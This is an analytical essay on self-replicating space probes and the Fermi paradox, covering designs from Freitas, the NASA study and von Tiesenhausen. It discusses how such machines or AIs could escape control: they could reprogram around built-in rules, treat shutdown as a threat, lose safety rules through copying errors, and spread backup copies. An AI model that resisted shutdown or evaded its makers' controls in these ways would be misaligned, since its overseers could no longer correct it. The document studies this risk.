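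Electronics nearly made the plan unworkable, because making the factory's computers at a steady rate from the first day would have required fabrication machines heavier than the entire seed. Freitas proposed that some general-purpose robots spend 267 years making only copies of themselves, and then all be rebuilt to make electronics.

Freitas based his estimates for REPRO on rough scaling. He had no detailed design for a ship of its size, admitted that its ultimate feasibility was unknown, and assumed that several technologies would improve tenfold. He put the cost at about $100 trillion, a hundred times that of Daedalus, so REPRO and its descendants would have to explore a hundred times as many stars to justify the expense. His figures are more useful for showing how the parts of the problem depend on one another than for predicting what anyone will build.

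### Five hundred years of growth, or fifteen hundred

Freitas calculated that the seed would take 390,000 years to build a new probe if it started as soon as it landed. On his figures, the seed can make its own weight in new machinery in about 75 years. An unfuelled probe weighs about 1,260 times as much as the seed, and because it uses rarer materials, each ton of it takes about 4.1 times as much work as a ton of factory. Multiplying these three figures gives roughly 390,000 years.

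If the seed instead uses everything it makes to enlarge itself, its mass after *t* years is 443 tons × e^(t/75), which doubles about every 52 years. After 500 years it is a factory of 346,000 tons, about 780 times its original mass. It then stops growing and builds the probe, which takes 390,000 ÷ 780, or 500 years, so the first copy leaves after 1,000 years instead of 390,000.

Nothing physical makes the growth stop at 500 years. Freitas considered letting it run two or three times as long:

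| Years of growth | Factory mass | Output of probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 443 tons | one in 390,000 years |
| 500 | 346,000 tons | one in 500 years |
| 1,000 | 270 million tons | three every two years |
| 1,500 | about 210 billion tons | about 1,200 a year |

He estimated that a moon 100 kilometres across holds enough material for about 40,000 probes. The last factory in the table makes 1,200 probes a year, so it would use up the moon in 33 years.

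Freitas presented longer growth as an opportunity, but the factory would also keep growing if the command to stop failed. There would be little to alarm anyone for most of that time, because after 1,000 of the 1,500 years the factory would still have only about an eight-hundredth of its final mass. Its makers might even have chosen to let it grow past 500 years, because Freitas's formula gives the earliest launch, after about 720 years, if the seed grows for about 640 years and then builds for about 75.

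Whether people on Earth could intervene depends mainly on distance. A report from Barnard's Star and a reply to it take twelve years, less than a quarter of the factory's doubling time. If someone were monitoring the reports and the factory carried out the order, the reply would arrive in time. With a factory 1,000 light-years away, the same exchange takes 2,000 years, and the factory would have consumed the moon before the order arrived. REPRO's computers send status reports home, but Freitas describes no command for shutting a factory down.

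### Errors, evolution and permission

Freitas's design for REPRO protects the probe's description of itself more carefully than it guards against growth. The seed carries six identical memory stores. Three stay near the factory, and three go into rock vaults on the far side of the moon in case of a catastrophe. The computers read each instruction from two stores chosen at random and use a third to settle any disagreement. Before a new probe leaves, they fill its blank stores with data checked against at least three of the originals. An error could get through only if the same damage occurred in at least two stores, which Freitas considered exceedingly unlikely.

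In his basic design, wear and error also eventually shut a factory down. He thought good maintenance might keep one running for 5,000 years, long enough to build nine probes. But he also suggested rebuilding a worn-out factory from the protected memory stores, or sending its last healthy probe back to start again on the same site. Either would make the system more productive by removing one of the few things that would stop it without anyone intervening.

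Freitas then estimated how soon the probes might evolve. He used the typical mutation rate of genes, about one in a million, and concluded that significant evolution would take at least a million generations, or a billion years at 1,000 years per generation. Exploring the whole Galaxy would take only about ten million years, so he expected the first waves of probes to change very little.

His estimate is reassuring about the slow accumulation of improvements, but losing a safety rule takes only one error. If a million probes are reproducing, a one-in-a-million error occurs about once per generation. He also assumes that machines would copy their descriptions about as accurately as living things copy genes. With all those memory stores, they might copy much more accurately, which would make both kinds of change rarer.

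Freitas also suggested that evolution would speed up if two probes that met at the same moon compared their memory stores and passed on a combination of the two. Useful changes could then spread between lines of probes instead of arising one after another in a single line, and evolution might take only one to ten million years. That would be fast enough for a simple ecology of machines, including predators and prey, to appear while the probes were still exploring. He thought the probes might even edit their stores deliberately, which he called an "exciting possibility". A probe that can edit its own description could presumably also remove a limit on growth, but he did not discuss this.

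Freitas ends the paper by asking whether an intelligent species owns its sun and planets, whether a probe may take material from a system whose inhabitants lack the intelligence or technology to object, and whether it should follow rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. He argued that the material loss would be trivial, since a typical giant planet holds enough fuel for about ten trillion probes. But he doubted that people would welcome an alien craft that began reproducing on one of Jupiter's moons without permission. He thought they would probably regard it as one of the "technological cancers loose in the Galaxy" that Dyson had described, and try to destroy it.

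Freitas suggested testing the first seed in our own Solar System, which would give its makers a chance to correct the design, as well as some starships they would not have to build themselves. He listed a thousand-year wait and the loss of local material as drawbacks. He did not mention that the makers would be nearby if the test went wrong, which is the main advantage for control.

### NASA's lunar factory

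NASA became interested in replicating machines for manufacturing on the Moon. At a workshop in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979, one group compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells there, both starting from 100 tons of equipment. An ordinary factory would need 6,000 years, and a self-copying one less than 20. That September the head of NASA, Robert Frosch, described the approach in a speech in San Francisco and credited it to Dyson.

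NASA's 1980 summer study still nearly left the subject out. According to Freitas and Merkle, its leaders had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems, but Frosch appeared in the third week and insisted that somebody look at them. Rodger Cliff, Richard Laing, Georg von Tiesenhausen and Freitas then broke away to form their own team.

The team's 100-ton lunar seed would unpack itself and grow into a factory able to copy its own mass in a year, about fifty times as fast as REPRO. The study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, recommended starting close to Earth partly so that people could step in if necessary. A radio signal reaches the Moon in little more than a second.

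The team was warier of using such machines on Earth, where they might compete with people for space and energy or bury them in waste. The mathematician Edward Moore had suggested in 1956 that self-reproducing barges could harvest minerals from the sea. Dyson pointed out that there might be so many barges that they kept colliding and their wrecks clogged the coasts. Adding machines to consume the wrecks would raise the problems of telling wrecks from working barges and deciding who owned them.

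Selling replicating factories would be another way to lose control of them. A manufacturer might sell only "mules", factories that lack some part or program they need to reproduce. The team expected a black market in kits that would let mules reproduce, and doubted that any government or company could contain the technology for long.

### Could anyone switch it off?

The team proposed two controls for factory-sized machines. The builders could fix the number of copies and generations in advance. Each machine would pass the generation count on to its copies instead of restarting it, and the last generation could not reproduce. Alternatively, a signal from Earth could cut the main power supply of one factory or all of them. The team thought this would be fairly easy because a factory gets its energy from a central plant, unlike an animal, whose cells each produce their own.

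The team was less confident about machines of between 100 kilograms and 10 tons, which might become too numerous to control. One remedy was to release predator machines that dismantle the others. Another was to build replicators that stop reproducing when they become crowded, or report to a central site for disassembly. The team warned that the predators would also need careful control, and preferred to build in the limits from the start.

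A few pages earlier, however, the same chapter gives reasons to doubt any built-in limit. A machine that can reproduce in an unprepared environment must deal with the unexpected, so it probably needs some ability to reprogram itself. It could then "program around" its makers' rules, including Asimov's laws. Putting the rules in permanent hardware would not be enough, since clever software can get round hardware and a machine that repairs itself can also rewire itself. Spreading the rules throughout the machine would probably fail as well. Leaving them out of the machine's stored description would not help either, because Laing had shown that a machine can in principle learn its own structure by inspecting itself, so it could still find them. The team concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee the good behaviour of an intelligent, conscious replicator, though it might be taught right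 and wrong and would probably stick to what it learned better than people do.

This argument covers only what such a machine could do, but deliberate escape also requires a motive. The chapter briefly provides a possible one when it suggests that advanced replicators may need "primitive survival instincts" to work on their own. A machine built to keep itself running might well treat a shutdown as a threat.

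The team called this the "unpluggability problem". They asked whether a machine could have an off switch that outsiders can use but it cannot disable, and did not find an answer. They then asked what the simplest machine capable of disabling its switch would need, and listed the abilities to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own parts. They thought a machine lacking any one of these probably could not work out how to prevent its own shutdown. They did not know whether having all four would be enough, and called the question urgent.

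One precaution would be to leave out one of the four abilities on the list. That may be practical on the Moon, because people on Earth can write the programs and send them up. But a probe at another star would need most of the abilities that make a machine hard to switch off. It would have to inspect and rebuild itself to last for centuries, and write new programs for conditions its makers had not foreseen.

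The team also required the machines to resist corrupting signals and commands, whether from other machines or from outside. This is sensible protection against sabotage, but it works against the power cut from Earth because the machine has to test whether each command is genuine. If the test is too strict, or a copying error alters it, the machine will reject a real order to stop as sabotage.

The chapter also describes how a population of replicators might drift away from its purpose without any machine planning to. If one factory does less of its other work and reproduces more, and its copies inherit this behaviour, they will soon outnumber the rest. Machines that help their relatives and dismantle unrelated machines would spread in the same way. So would machines that falsely signal kinship to get free repairs, until others evolved ways to detect them. The team took these arguments from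 evolutionary biology and thought they might apply even better to machines than to animals, because a machine's behaviour comes so directly from its inherited program.

The team did not call for abandoning the project. They quoted the physicist J. P. Wesley, who had written in 1974 that "Machines will make carbon-based life extinct", and thought him unduly pessimistic. In their view, people might dominate the machines, the machines might dominate people, or the two might live separately or in partnership, which was the outcome they hoped for.

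### Bradley's virus

In an appendix to the study, W. E. Bradley described a more modest kind of runaway. He had visited a company in Muncy, Pennsylvania, whose machine shop, foundry and woodworking shop could together make nearly everything in the plant. He wondered whether robots, which he called "factons", could replace the human operators. A facton would carry work from machine to machine, run the lathes and drills, and assemble a complete new shop, including more factons. Computer chips would still have to come from outside.

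Bradley noticed that a facton with a faulty program might behave like a virus. It could enter a healthy shop and use the machines to build only more factons with the same faulty program, much as a biological virus makes a cell produce more virus. The faulty facton needs no intelligence and no ability to build a shop of its own. If it spread too far, it would run out of shops to infect, but by then it might have ruined many of them.

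His method of catching errors would not reliably stop it. He proposed comparing the programs of different shops and, when two disagreed, consulting a third or a fourth to find out which was wrong. That works while faulty copies are rare. But he also wrote that "The test of correctness is the ability to self-replicate". A virus passes that test easily, as does a shop that has lost a rule about where it may dig, so the test misses any harmful change that machines can pass on to their copies.

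### Keeping the copies subordinate

Von Tiesenhausen, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, returned to the question after the study. His *Management and Control of Self-Replicating Systems* (1982) sets out a scheme for fields of factories on the surface of a planet or moon. The scheme has three control systems, which he modelled loosely on an animal's nervous system.

The autonomous system controls a factory's internal workings. It continuously compares the factory with a stored model of how it should run and corrects any difference, much as a body regulates its temperature. The external system reacts to the surroundings with stored responses, and ignores anything below a set threshold so that trivial events do not overload it. It can also learn a little. An intelligent system, which von Tiesenhausen thought most factories would not need, can reason, make decisions and act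 in situations that nobody could have programmed for.

Von Tiesenhausen restricted the intelligent system to the top of the organisation, above the individual factories. It could coordinate and reinforce the external system but would have no access to the autonomous one, which keeps everything running. He did not explain how this barrier would hold against a system able to reason about it, although his own team had argued less than two years earlier that hardware barriers might not hold.

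Von Tiesenhausen's plan for growth is more convincing. A supervisory program stops the field from expanding when it reaches its planned capacity, and reprograms any factory with a copying error. Only the first factory holds this program, and its copies receive just the subordinate instructions they need. Once a factory has made its share of copies, it can take apart its reproductive machinery and use the pieces for production. This is much safer than a rule against reproducing, because a single changed instruction cannot restart reproduction in a factory that lacks the machinery. However, he weakened this safeguard by allowing factories to convert production equipment back into reproductive machinery if the field needed to grow.

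This arrangement concentrates the risk in the first factory, because if its supervisory program is wrong, no other factory can correct it. Von Neumann had faced the same problem and conceded that nothing would check his checking machine for errors.

The scheme is also hard to extend to starships. A lunar factory can work without the master program because the factory that holds it is nearby. A probe sent to another star has to start a new field of factories on its own, so every probe would have to carry the master program, which von Tiesenhausen wanted to keep from nearly all the copies.

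The NASA study only outlined how interstellar probes might be controlled. Freitas and Gilbreath call the problems of tracking and controlling a growing number of them "staggering". The study's suggested solution included a chain of command in which each probe communicates only with its parent and its offspring, and relay stations pass orders down the generations. Earth would not have to contact millions of probes directly, but an order could get lost at any link. If every link has a 99 per cent chance of working, an order has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred of them. If a link fails permanently, Earth can no longer reach the probes beyond it.

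Von Tiesenhausen finished with a list of questions for further work, including how much people should intervene, at what points and in what form. He later told Freitas that he had submitted a proposal to NASA for another study of replicating systems, but apparently nothing came of it. Frosch had left the agency when the presidency changed hands in 1981, and the new leadership did not fund the lunar factory.

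## Why did runaway probes enter the debate about extraterrestrials?

According to a much-repeated story, the physicist Enrico Fermi was at lunch with colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 when he asked, "Where is everybody?" They had been discussing UFO sightings and knew what he meant, according to Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*. His point was that if ships can travel between stars, somebody should have come here by now. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no extraterrestrials even though they seem to have had time to spread.

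Self-replicating probes made the lack of evidence for extraterrestrials harder to explain, because a civilization would need to build only a few to spread across the galaxy. The danger of losing control of them then suggested a possible explanation. If such probes are too risky to build, their absence doesn't show that nobody is out there.

In a 1964 letter to *Scientific American*, quoted in *Greening the Heavens* (Moynihan, 2020), Freeman Dyson suggested that intelligence might produce isolated philosopher-kings who share their wisdom across the heavens, or it might be "a cancer of purposeless technological exploitation". He calculated that such a cancer could spread over a whole galaxy in a few million years. In 1972 *The New York Times* asked in a headline whether the Galaxy would reveal such a cancer. In that article, Dyson offered a gentler possibility, a civilisation that grows trees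 on comets and spreads from one comet to the next.

Dyson used cancer as an image for a whole civilisation whose growth continues after it has stopped serving any purpose. None of the passages Moynihan quotes involves a machine that escapes its makers, but later writers applied the same image to probes.

### Tipler's argument

The astrophysicist Michael Hart was apparently the first to publish the argument that extraterrestrials are not here and therefore do not exist, according to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016). His 1975 paper starts from what he called Fact A, that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth now. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) lists the four possible explanations: interstellar travel is impossible, extraterrestrials choose not to come, they have not had time to get here, or they came in the past and left. Hart thought none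 of these was adequate. He wrote mostly about living colonists and mentioned robots in only one sentence, as possible crew for ships carrying frozen embryos.

Frank Tipler put the machines at the centre. His 1980 paper, *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A civilisation able to reach other stars would build self-replicating probes.
2. The probes would fill the Galaxy in much less time than it has existed.
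3. There are no such probes in the Solar System.
4. So no such civilisation has ever arisen elsewhere in the Galaxy.

The first premise is mainly about money. Tipler thought any advanced civilisation would find the method irresistible because it would pay only for the first probe. His probes also had to be intelligent. When Martin Gardner dismissed intelligent machines as a fantasy, someone, apparently Tipler, replied in The New York Review of Books by pointing to how fast computers were improving.

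For the second premise, Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes Tipler's figure of less than 300 million years. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old. To cross its 100,000 light-years in 300 million years, the probes would need to average only 100 kilometres a second, a three-thousandth of the speed of light. At that pace, a hop of five light-years takes 15,000 years. A ship flying at a tenth of the speed of light would make the trip in fifty years, which leaves nearly 15,000 years to build its copies, and Freitas allowed REPRO only a thousand years for this.

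The estimate assumes that probes keep heading outward and replicate faster than they fail. Geoffrey Landis argued in 1998 that colonisation might instead percolate through the Galaxy, with some colonies sending out new ones and others not, which could leave large regions empty, including ours. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies that this describes settlers looking for somewhere to live, whereas a probe needs only raw materials and is programmed to move on whether or not the system is pleasant. That holds for probes that work as designed, but a wave of probes that often broke down would also leave gaps.

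for machines that work as designed, although a wave of probes that often broke down would leave gaps too.

The third premise is weaker than it sounds. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985), Freitas called the argument a sophism and disputed the step from "we see no visitors" to "there are none". An orbiting camera has mapped the Moon at a resolution of half a metre, but in a 2022 paper Ellery mentions some 10,000 candidate asteroids as well. Finding a human-sized object on those would take images five times as sharp, at 10 centimetres per pixel. A dead machine could easily lie unnoticed on one of them.

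Tipler's supporters can answer that there should be many probes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, multiplies four quantities: the number of societies that have ever lived around a star, counting colonies (at least 100,000), the share that send probes (at least a tenth), the number of missions each one launches (at least one) and the fraction of the Galaxy each mission reaches (at least a hundredth). The lowest values give 100 probes in the Solar System and the highest give 100 billion. But the formula counts every probe that ever arrived, including any that broke down half a billion years ago. Astronomers would have noticed 100 billion probes, but their observations don't rule out 100 broken ones.

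People outside astronomy also took the argument seriously, including Senator William Proxmire, who persuaded Congress to cut off NASA's search for extraterrestrial signals in 1981.

### Too dangerous to build

Tipler repeated his case in *Physics Today* in April 1981, and the magazine printed replies in March 1982. One correspondent, Leonard Ornstein, disputed the claim that the Galaxy would be too full of probes for us to miss them. The letter just before his compared theorists of alien societies to Aristotle attempting physics with far too little data. Science Frontiers' *Don't build von neumann machines* (1982) highlighted a different worry from the exchange, that the probes might turn on their makers or that radiation might alter them on the way.

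Carl Sagan and William Newman developed that worry in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). Their best-known objection was to the first premise. They argued that a prudent civilisation would not build interstellar replicators and would try to prevent anyone else from building them. They also disputed Tipler's rates of expansion and his assumption that civilisations want to expand without limit, and suggested that visitors might have deliberately bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here.

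To support this, they calculated that if probes multiplied exponentially, a single one could convert the entire mass of the Galaxy into copies of itself within two million years, as *Cosmological thinking* (2010) reports. That is enough time for the doubling, since a probe of 10,000 tons would need about 115 doublings to use up the Galaxy's ordinary matter, leaving more than 17,000 years for each. Travel is harder, because at Tipler's minimum pace, probes would get less than 700 light-years from home in that time. The conversion would therefore require much faster ships, as well as machines that can take stars apart, because stars contain most of the material.

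This would hardly reassure a prudent civilisation, since losing its own solar system would be bad enough. Wiley describes the fear that a mutation would lead the probes either to wipe out the homeworld or to overcome every limit on their reproduction.

### One exception is enough

Relying on prudence works only if every civilisation is prudent. David Brin called the general point the principle of non-exclusiveness. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains it as the idea that alien species will not all behave alike, so it takes only one to send out probes. If a thousand civilisations had arisen, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of never building a replicator, the chance that all of them would refrain would be about one in 23,000.

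Sagan and Newman had two replies to this. The first was that civilisations' choices might not be independent, because they all face the same danger and might all recognise it. That would make restraint more common, but it would not stop a civilisation that sees the danger and is desperate, careless or thinks it can manage the risk. The second was that prudent civilisations would stop reckless ones.

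Distance makes enforcement difficult. A civilisation 1,000 light-years away would learn of a launch a thousand years late, and its ships would take more than another thousand years to arrive. To act in time, it would need forces stationed near almost every star where a technological species might appear. The obvious way to station them is with self-replicating probes, but Tipler could then ask why none of those probes are in our solar system.

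Tipler also addressed how to control the probes. According to Wiley, he accepted that mutation was a danger but said that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, and could build restrictions so deeply into the machine that any altered copy would never function. Ellery's 2025 paper adds error-correcting codes and a cap on generations like the NASA team's.

A cap on generations would do little to limit the number of probes if they were meant to explore the whole Galaxy. Reaching a star 50,000 light-years away in hops of five light-years takes 10,000 generations, but the disaster Sagan and Newman described takes only about 115 doublings. A cap high enough to allow the trip would be too high to prevent the disaster. The probes' makers would need some other rule, such as building nothing in a system that already has a probe, and that rule would have to be copied intact through all 10,000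 generations.

Whether civilisations can control their probes hardly matters to the argument about extraterrestrials, though, because controlled and runaway probes would both have reached us. The danger of runaway probes supports Sagan and Newman's argument only if it stops every civilisation from building the first one. If one civilisation built them and lost control, its probes should be even more conspicuous than the ones Tipler had in mind.

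### Deadly probes

Brin's review *The "Great Silence"* (1983) included the possibility that the dangerous machines exist and are the reason for the silence. He called them "deadly probes" and acknowledged Saberhagen's stories. In his version, known as the berserker hypothesis, self-replicating machines listen for the radio signals of young civilisations and destroy the source.

The hostile-probe explanation has an advantage over Sagan and Newman's because it doesn't require civilisations to show restraint. A single frightened or malicious civilisation could have launched the machines, or a mutation could have produced them from harmless ones. Every later civilisation would then fall silent, so the explanation works even if intelligent life is common.

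Ellery's 2025 paper gives a reason why somebody might launch runaway probes on purpose. He treats first contact as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. When the same parties meet repeatedly, retaliation and trust can make cooperation the better choice. Ellery argues that in a single encounter with a complete stranger, the better choice is to destroy the other side. But this depends on a first strike that works. If the stranger already has probes around a hundred stars, attacking its home planet creates an enemy without removing the threat.

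The main difficulty is that life on Earth has survived. For more than two billion years, Earth's atmosphere has contained plenty of oxygen, a sign of life that a telescope could detect from a great distance. Berserkers that destroyed all life, like Saberhagen's, would have had ample time to detect it.

Brin's machines avoid that problem by waiting for radio signals before they act, so they have had only about a century to reach us. Suppose our broadcasts became detectable ninety years ago and a berserker travels at a tenth of the speed of light. One stationed eight light-years away would have detected us after eight years and taken another eighty to get here, so it should have arrived by now. One twenty light-years away would still be on its way. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against berserkers in the Solar System, but weak evidence against more distant ones. Yet the hypothesis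 requires enough berserkers to catch every civilisation before it spreads, and if there were that many, one ought to have been stationed in the Solar System.

A subtler reply is that only survivors can ask the question. If berserkers had destroyed life on Earth a billion years ago, nobody would be here to count that as evidence that they exist. How strongly our survival counts against berserkers therefore depends on how we reason from the fact that we exist as observers.

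### Infected galaxies

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) extends Tipler's argument from one galaxy to the universe and deliberately says little about the probes. In his model an "infection" is anything that spreads by itself and leaves a region without observers like us. It need not kill anything, and it could be a replicating machine, an AI or something nobody has thought of.

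The model has three adjustable quantities: how often a galaxy produces an infection, how fast infections travel, and how early in cosmic history they could begin. From these Kipping works out *X*, the average number of infections that have started close enough and early enough to reach a typical galaxy by now. If they start at random, the infected fraction of galaxies is

f = 1 − e^(−X).

When *X* is 0.69, half of all galaxies are infected, and when it is 6.9, 99.9 per cent are. *X* rises in proportion to how often infections start, so making them only ten times as common takes the universe from half full to almost completely full. Speed matters more, because an infection that travels ten times as fast reaches a thousand times the volume. The half-full point falls at these values:

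| Speed of spread | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Galaxies per infection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million |
| close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion |

The later start allows 2.8 billion years for the oldest known rocky planets to form and another 4.5 billion for a species like ours to evolve. The earlier start leaves out the time for planets to form. Kipping told Universe Today that he had expected the expansion of the universe to keep most galaxies out of each other's reach, and was surprised that it didn't at a tenth of the speed of light. Many infections start in different places and fill in the gaps between them, so no single one has to cross the universe.

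The weak point in Kipping's argument is the journey between galaxies. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would have to last 25 million years without passing an asteroid it could use for repairs. Kipping also assumes that infections never burn out and that each starts spreading as soon as it appears. A critic who rejects any of these assumptions can still accept Tipler's argument for our own galaxy.

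Kipping then asks whether our existence rules out a nearly full universe, and finds that the answer depends on a disputed choice between principles for reasoning about observers. Under one of them, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Since every observer lives in an uninfected region, finding ourselves in one tells us almost nothing about how rare such regions are. For the same reason, our survival alone is little evidence against the berserker hypothesis.

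The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to possible universes with more observers. Kipping supposes that civilisations arise in proportion to the rate λ at which infections start, so the number of surviving observers varies as λe^(−kλ), where *k* combines the other factors in the model. This number peaks when kλ = 1, with about 63 per cent of galaxies infected, because a lower rate produces fewer civilisations and a higher rate lets infections crowd out more of them. On this reasoning, infections probably occur somewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether this assumption or a rival principle is right, and Kipping does not claim to settle the question.

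### When the probe is the intelligence

Tipler's intelligent probes raise a problem that checking for copying errors can't solve. Wiley thinks fears that probes would spread like a cancer come from a bias against machine minds. He imagines an advanced probe at least as intelligent as a person, which would notice if one of its offspring was dangerously abnormal. He suggests that if we can't imagine the disaster happening to a group of "brilliant and wise humans" exploring the Galaxy, we should dismiss it for probes too.

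That test depends largely on the word "wise." A brilliant machine might detect every fault in its copies and still have a goal its makers would hate, and its skill at catching errors would then only help it preserve that goal. Ellery comes closer to this problem in 2025. He writes that a self-replicating probe needs a capable AI, and that its makers must also constrain that AI so that it does no harm. He warns that a superintelligence able to act in the physical world could threaten humanity as a competitor for resources.

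AI has also become a proposed explanation for the silence. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson used the term Great Filter for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. At least one step in that process must be extremely unlikely, and it may still be ahead of us. In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett suggested that AI could be the filter, if it develops so quickly that it destroys civilisations before they settle more than one planet.

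AI disaster does not readily explain why the sky looks empty, because the AI would remain after its makers were gone. An AI able to defeat its makers and run their industry would also be able to build probes, and it might have fewer reasons to stay at home than they did. Fermi's question would then apply to the AI.

Kipping's figures show how strong the objection is. If infections spread at a tenth of the speed of light, more than about one per 100,000 galaxies would leave 99.9 per cent of galaxies infected. If that is incompatible with what we see, and an average of just one civilisation per galaxy has lost control to an AI, then fewer than one in 100,000 of those AIs can have gone on to spread. Kipping finds it hard to imagine any future filter strong enough to make spreading that rare.

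Some AI disasters would leave nothing that could spread through space. People might use AI to design a pathogen or fight a war, and the machines might then stop working for lack of maintenance. A rogue AI might also take over the planet before its robots could make their own chips, and then lose the factories that kept it running, which would be a failure of closure. Garrett's explanation of the silence therefore works best for AIs that are dangerous but not very capable, and worst for the superintelligence that most worries writers on existential risk.

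### AIs that stay at home, or keep quiet

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed in 2026 that civilisations hand more and more decisions to AI as their affairs become too complicated to manage. He argued that a rational AI would abandon plans to colonise the Galaxy if the civilisation's motives were mainly prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, accepts that an AI might not care about prestige or empire, but objects that what is rational depends on the goal. An AI that wants to preserve life or knowledge, or simply to survive, has a reason to keep a copy near another star.

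Ivliev puts this as an inequality. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything in one place, *V* the value of what it would destroy, and *c* the value of the resources a backup would take. The backup is worth making if *pV* > *c*. He thinks *c* would be tiny. A 10-kilogram probe at one per cent of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about what a square kilometre of perfectly efficient solar panels in space near Earth would collect in nine hours.

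The inequality leaves out the danger that worried Sagan and Newman. If there is a chance *q* that the backup programme goes wrong and causes a loss *D*, the condition becomes pV > c + qD. A backup that takes almost no resources to launch might still not be worth launching if its descendants could come back as rivals. An AI might take this risk more seriously than people do, since a distant copy whose goals had changed would be as capable as the original. This gives Popov a better argument than the one about prestige, but every AI would still have to accept it, because Brin's principle applies to machines as much as to their makers.

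Ivliev expects the AIs that do expand to be careful and hard to see. They would use small probes that lie dormant for long periods and make only two or three copies each. He calls this bounded growth and expects the makers to be able to shut down any node. But runaway growth can also begin with each probe making two or three copies. His figures run from about 10,000 target systems to as many as a billion nodes within a few million years, or roughly seventeen doublings, and only the probes' obedience to a rule would prevent further doubling. A shutdown order could arrive too late, as it would for a distant REPRO factory.

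Quiet expansion would explain why astronomers have found no galaxy glowing with the waste heat of enormous industries. But it doesn't show that the Galaxy is full of hidden AIs, and Ivliev thinks it simpler to suppose that no old civilisation with self-sustaining, AI-run industry in space ever arose within reach of us than that such civilisations arose and all stayed hidden.

An AI that expands at nearly the speed of light could also be hard to see because its probes would arrive soon after the light from their launch. If they set out from a billion light-years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light, we would have about ten million years of warning, which is short compared with the journey. Observers in most places the probes had not yet reached would see no sign of them. Distant AIs could therefore exist without our seeing them, but this doesn't explain the absence of old ones in our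 own galaxy, which would have had billions of years to get here.

Searching the solar system is the only direct test for probes that may have reached it. Ivliev suggests searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive objects. In a 2025 paper, Ellery proposes looking for traces of a working probe. If it built nuclear reactors from lunar rock, they could have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. He also thinks a probe might have buried a gift on the Moon, where only a technologically advanced species could find it, in exchange for the materials it took. He suggests that the gift might be a universal constructor.

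## Would copying errors turn probes against their makers?

Sagan and Newman feared that a copying error could turn a useful probe into a menace, while Tipler thought good engineering would prevent it. Later researchers disagree about what errors would do to a whole population of probes.

In von Neumann's analysis, a machine can pass on an error only if its copying machinery still works. Such errors are much more likely to remove a rule than to create a new purpose, so a mutant probe would be very unlikely to set out to attack its makers. But if it had lost the rule against mining planets that bear life, its descendants might mine a city for its refined metal. They would threaten the makers only if they spread back toward home, which they might do if they had also lost the rule against building at stars that already have a probe.

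### Growth and drift together

Suppose each probe builds *m* copies before it wears out, and each copy has a chance *v* of working well enough to reproduce. Each probe then leaves *mv* working offspring on average, and the population can keep growing only if *mv* is more than one. This can happen even when many copies fail. If each probe builds two copies and 40 per cent fail, *mv* is 1.2, and the population grows about 9,000-fold in fifty generations.

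A probe can work without being an exact copy of its parent. If each copy has a 99.9 per cent chance of being exact, the chance that a probe still has the original design after *n* generations is 0.999ⁿ. That is about 37 per cent after 1,000 generations and one in 22,000 after 10,000, roughly the number of five-light-year hops needed to cross half the Galaxy. As long as the errors don't interfere with reproduction, the population grows just as fast while the original design becomes rare.

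Most errors would probably be either harmless or fatal. Suppose one copy in a thousand contains an error, and one error in a thousand removes a safety rule but leaves reproduction intact. A rule would then be lost in one copy in a million. Even after 10,000 generations, only about 1 per cent of lines would have lost a rule this way, so makers who inspected a few typical probes would find nothing wrong. But putting a probe at each of the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars takes about 100 billion copies, so the loss would happen about 100,000 times.

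Some of these mutants would also multiply faster than the originals. If the missing rule had limited each probe to two copies and a mutant makes three, the mutant's line will be about 58 times as large as an original line after ten generations. All this could happen long before the million generations that Freitas allowed for significant evolution.

Wiley argues that 100 billion copies is a small number by biological standards. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that exploring the whole Galaxy would carry about a 100,000th of one person's cancer risk, even if engineers did no better than evolution. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, reject the comparison because each probe would contain many parts comparable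 to cells, as well as complex software. The comparison also leaves out the number of generations in each line of descent. Most human cells can divide only about fifty times, which gives errors few generations to build up, whereas some lines of probes would go through thousands. Nicholson and Forgan still agree with Wiley that the fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

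### Probes that wear out

Copying errors might instead protect the makers by ruining the probes before they got far. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) takes the idea of error catastrophe from cell biology. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, including those in the next generation of ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation makes more mistakes than the last, until the cell can no longer make proteins. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate stabilizes, and living cells normally stay above that level.

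A probe's machine tools also build the next probe's machine tools. A lathe that cuts slightly inaccurately will make a slightly worse lathe, even if the probe's computer has no wrong bits. Protecting the stored description, as Freitas did with REPRO's six memory stores, would not prevent this.

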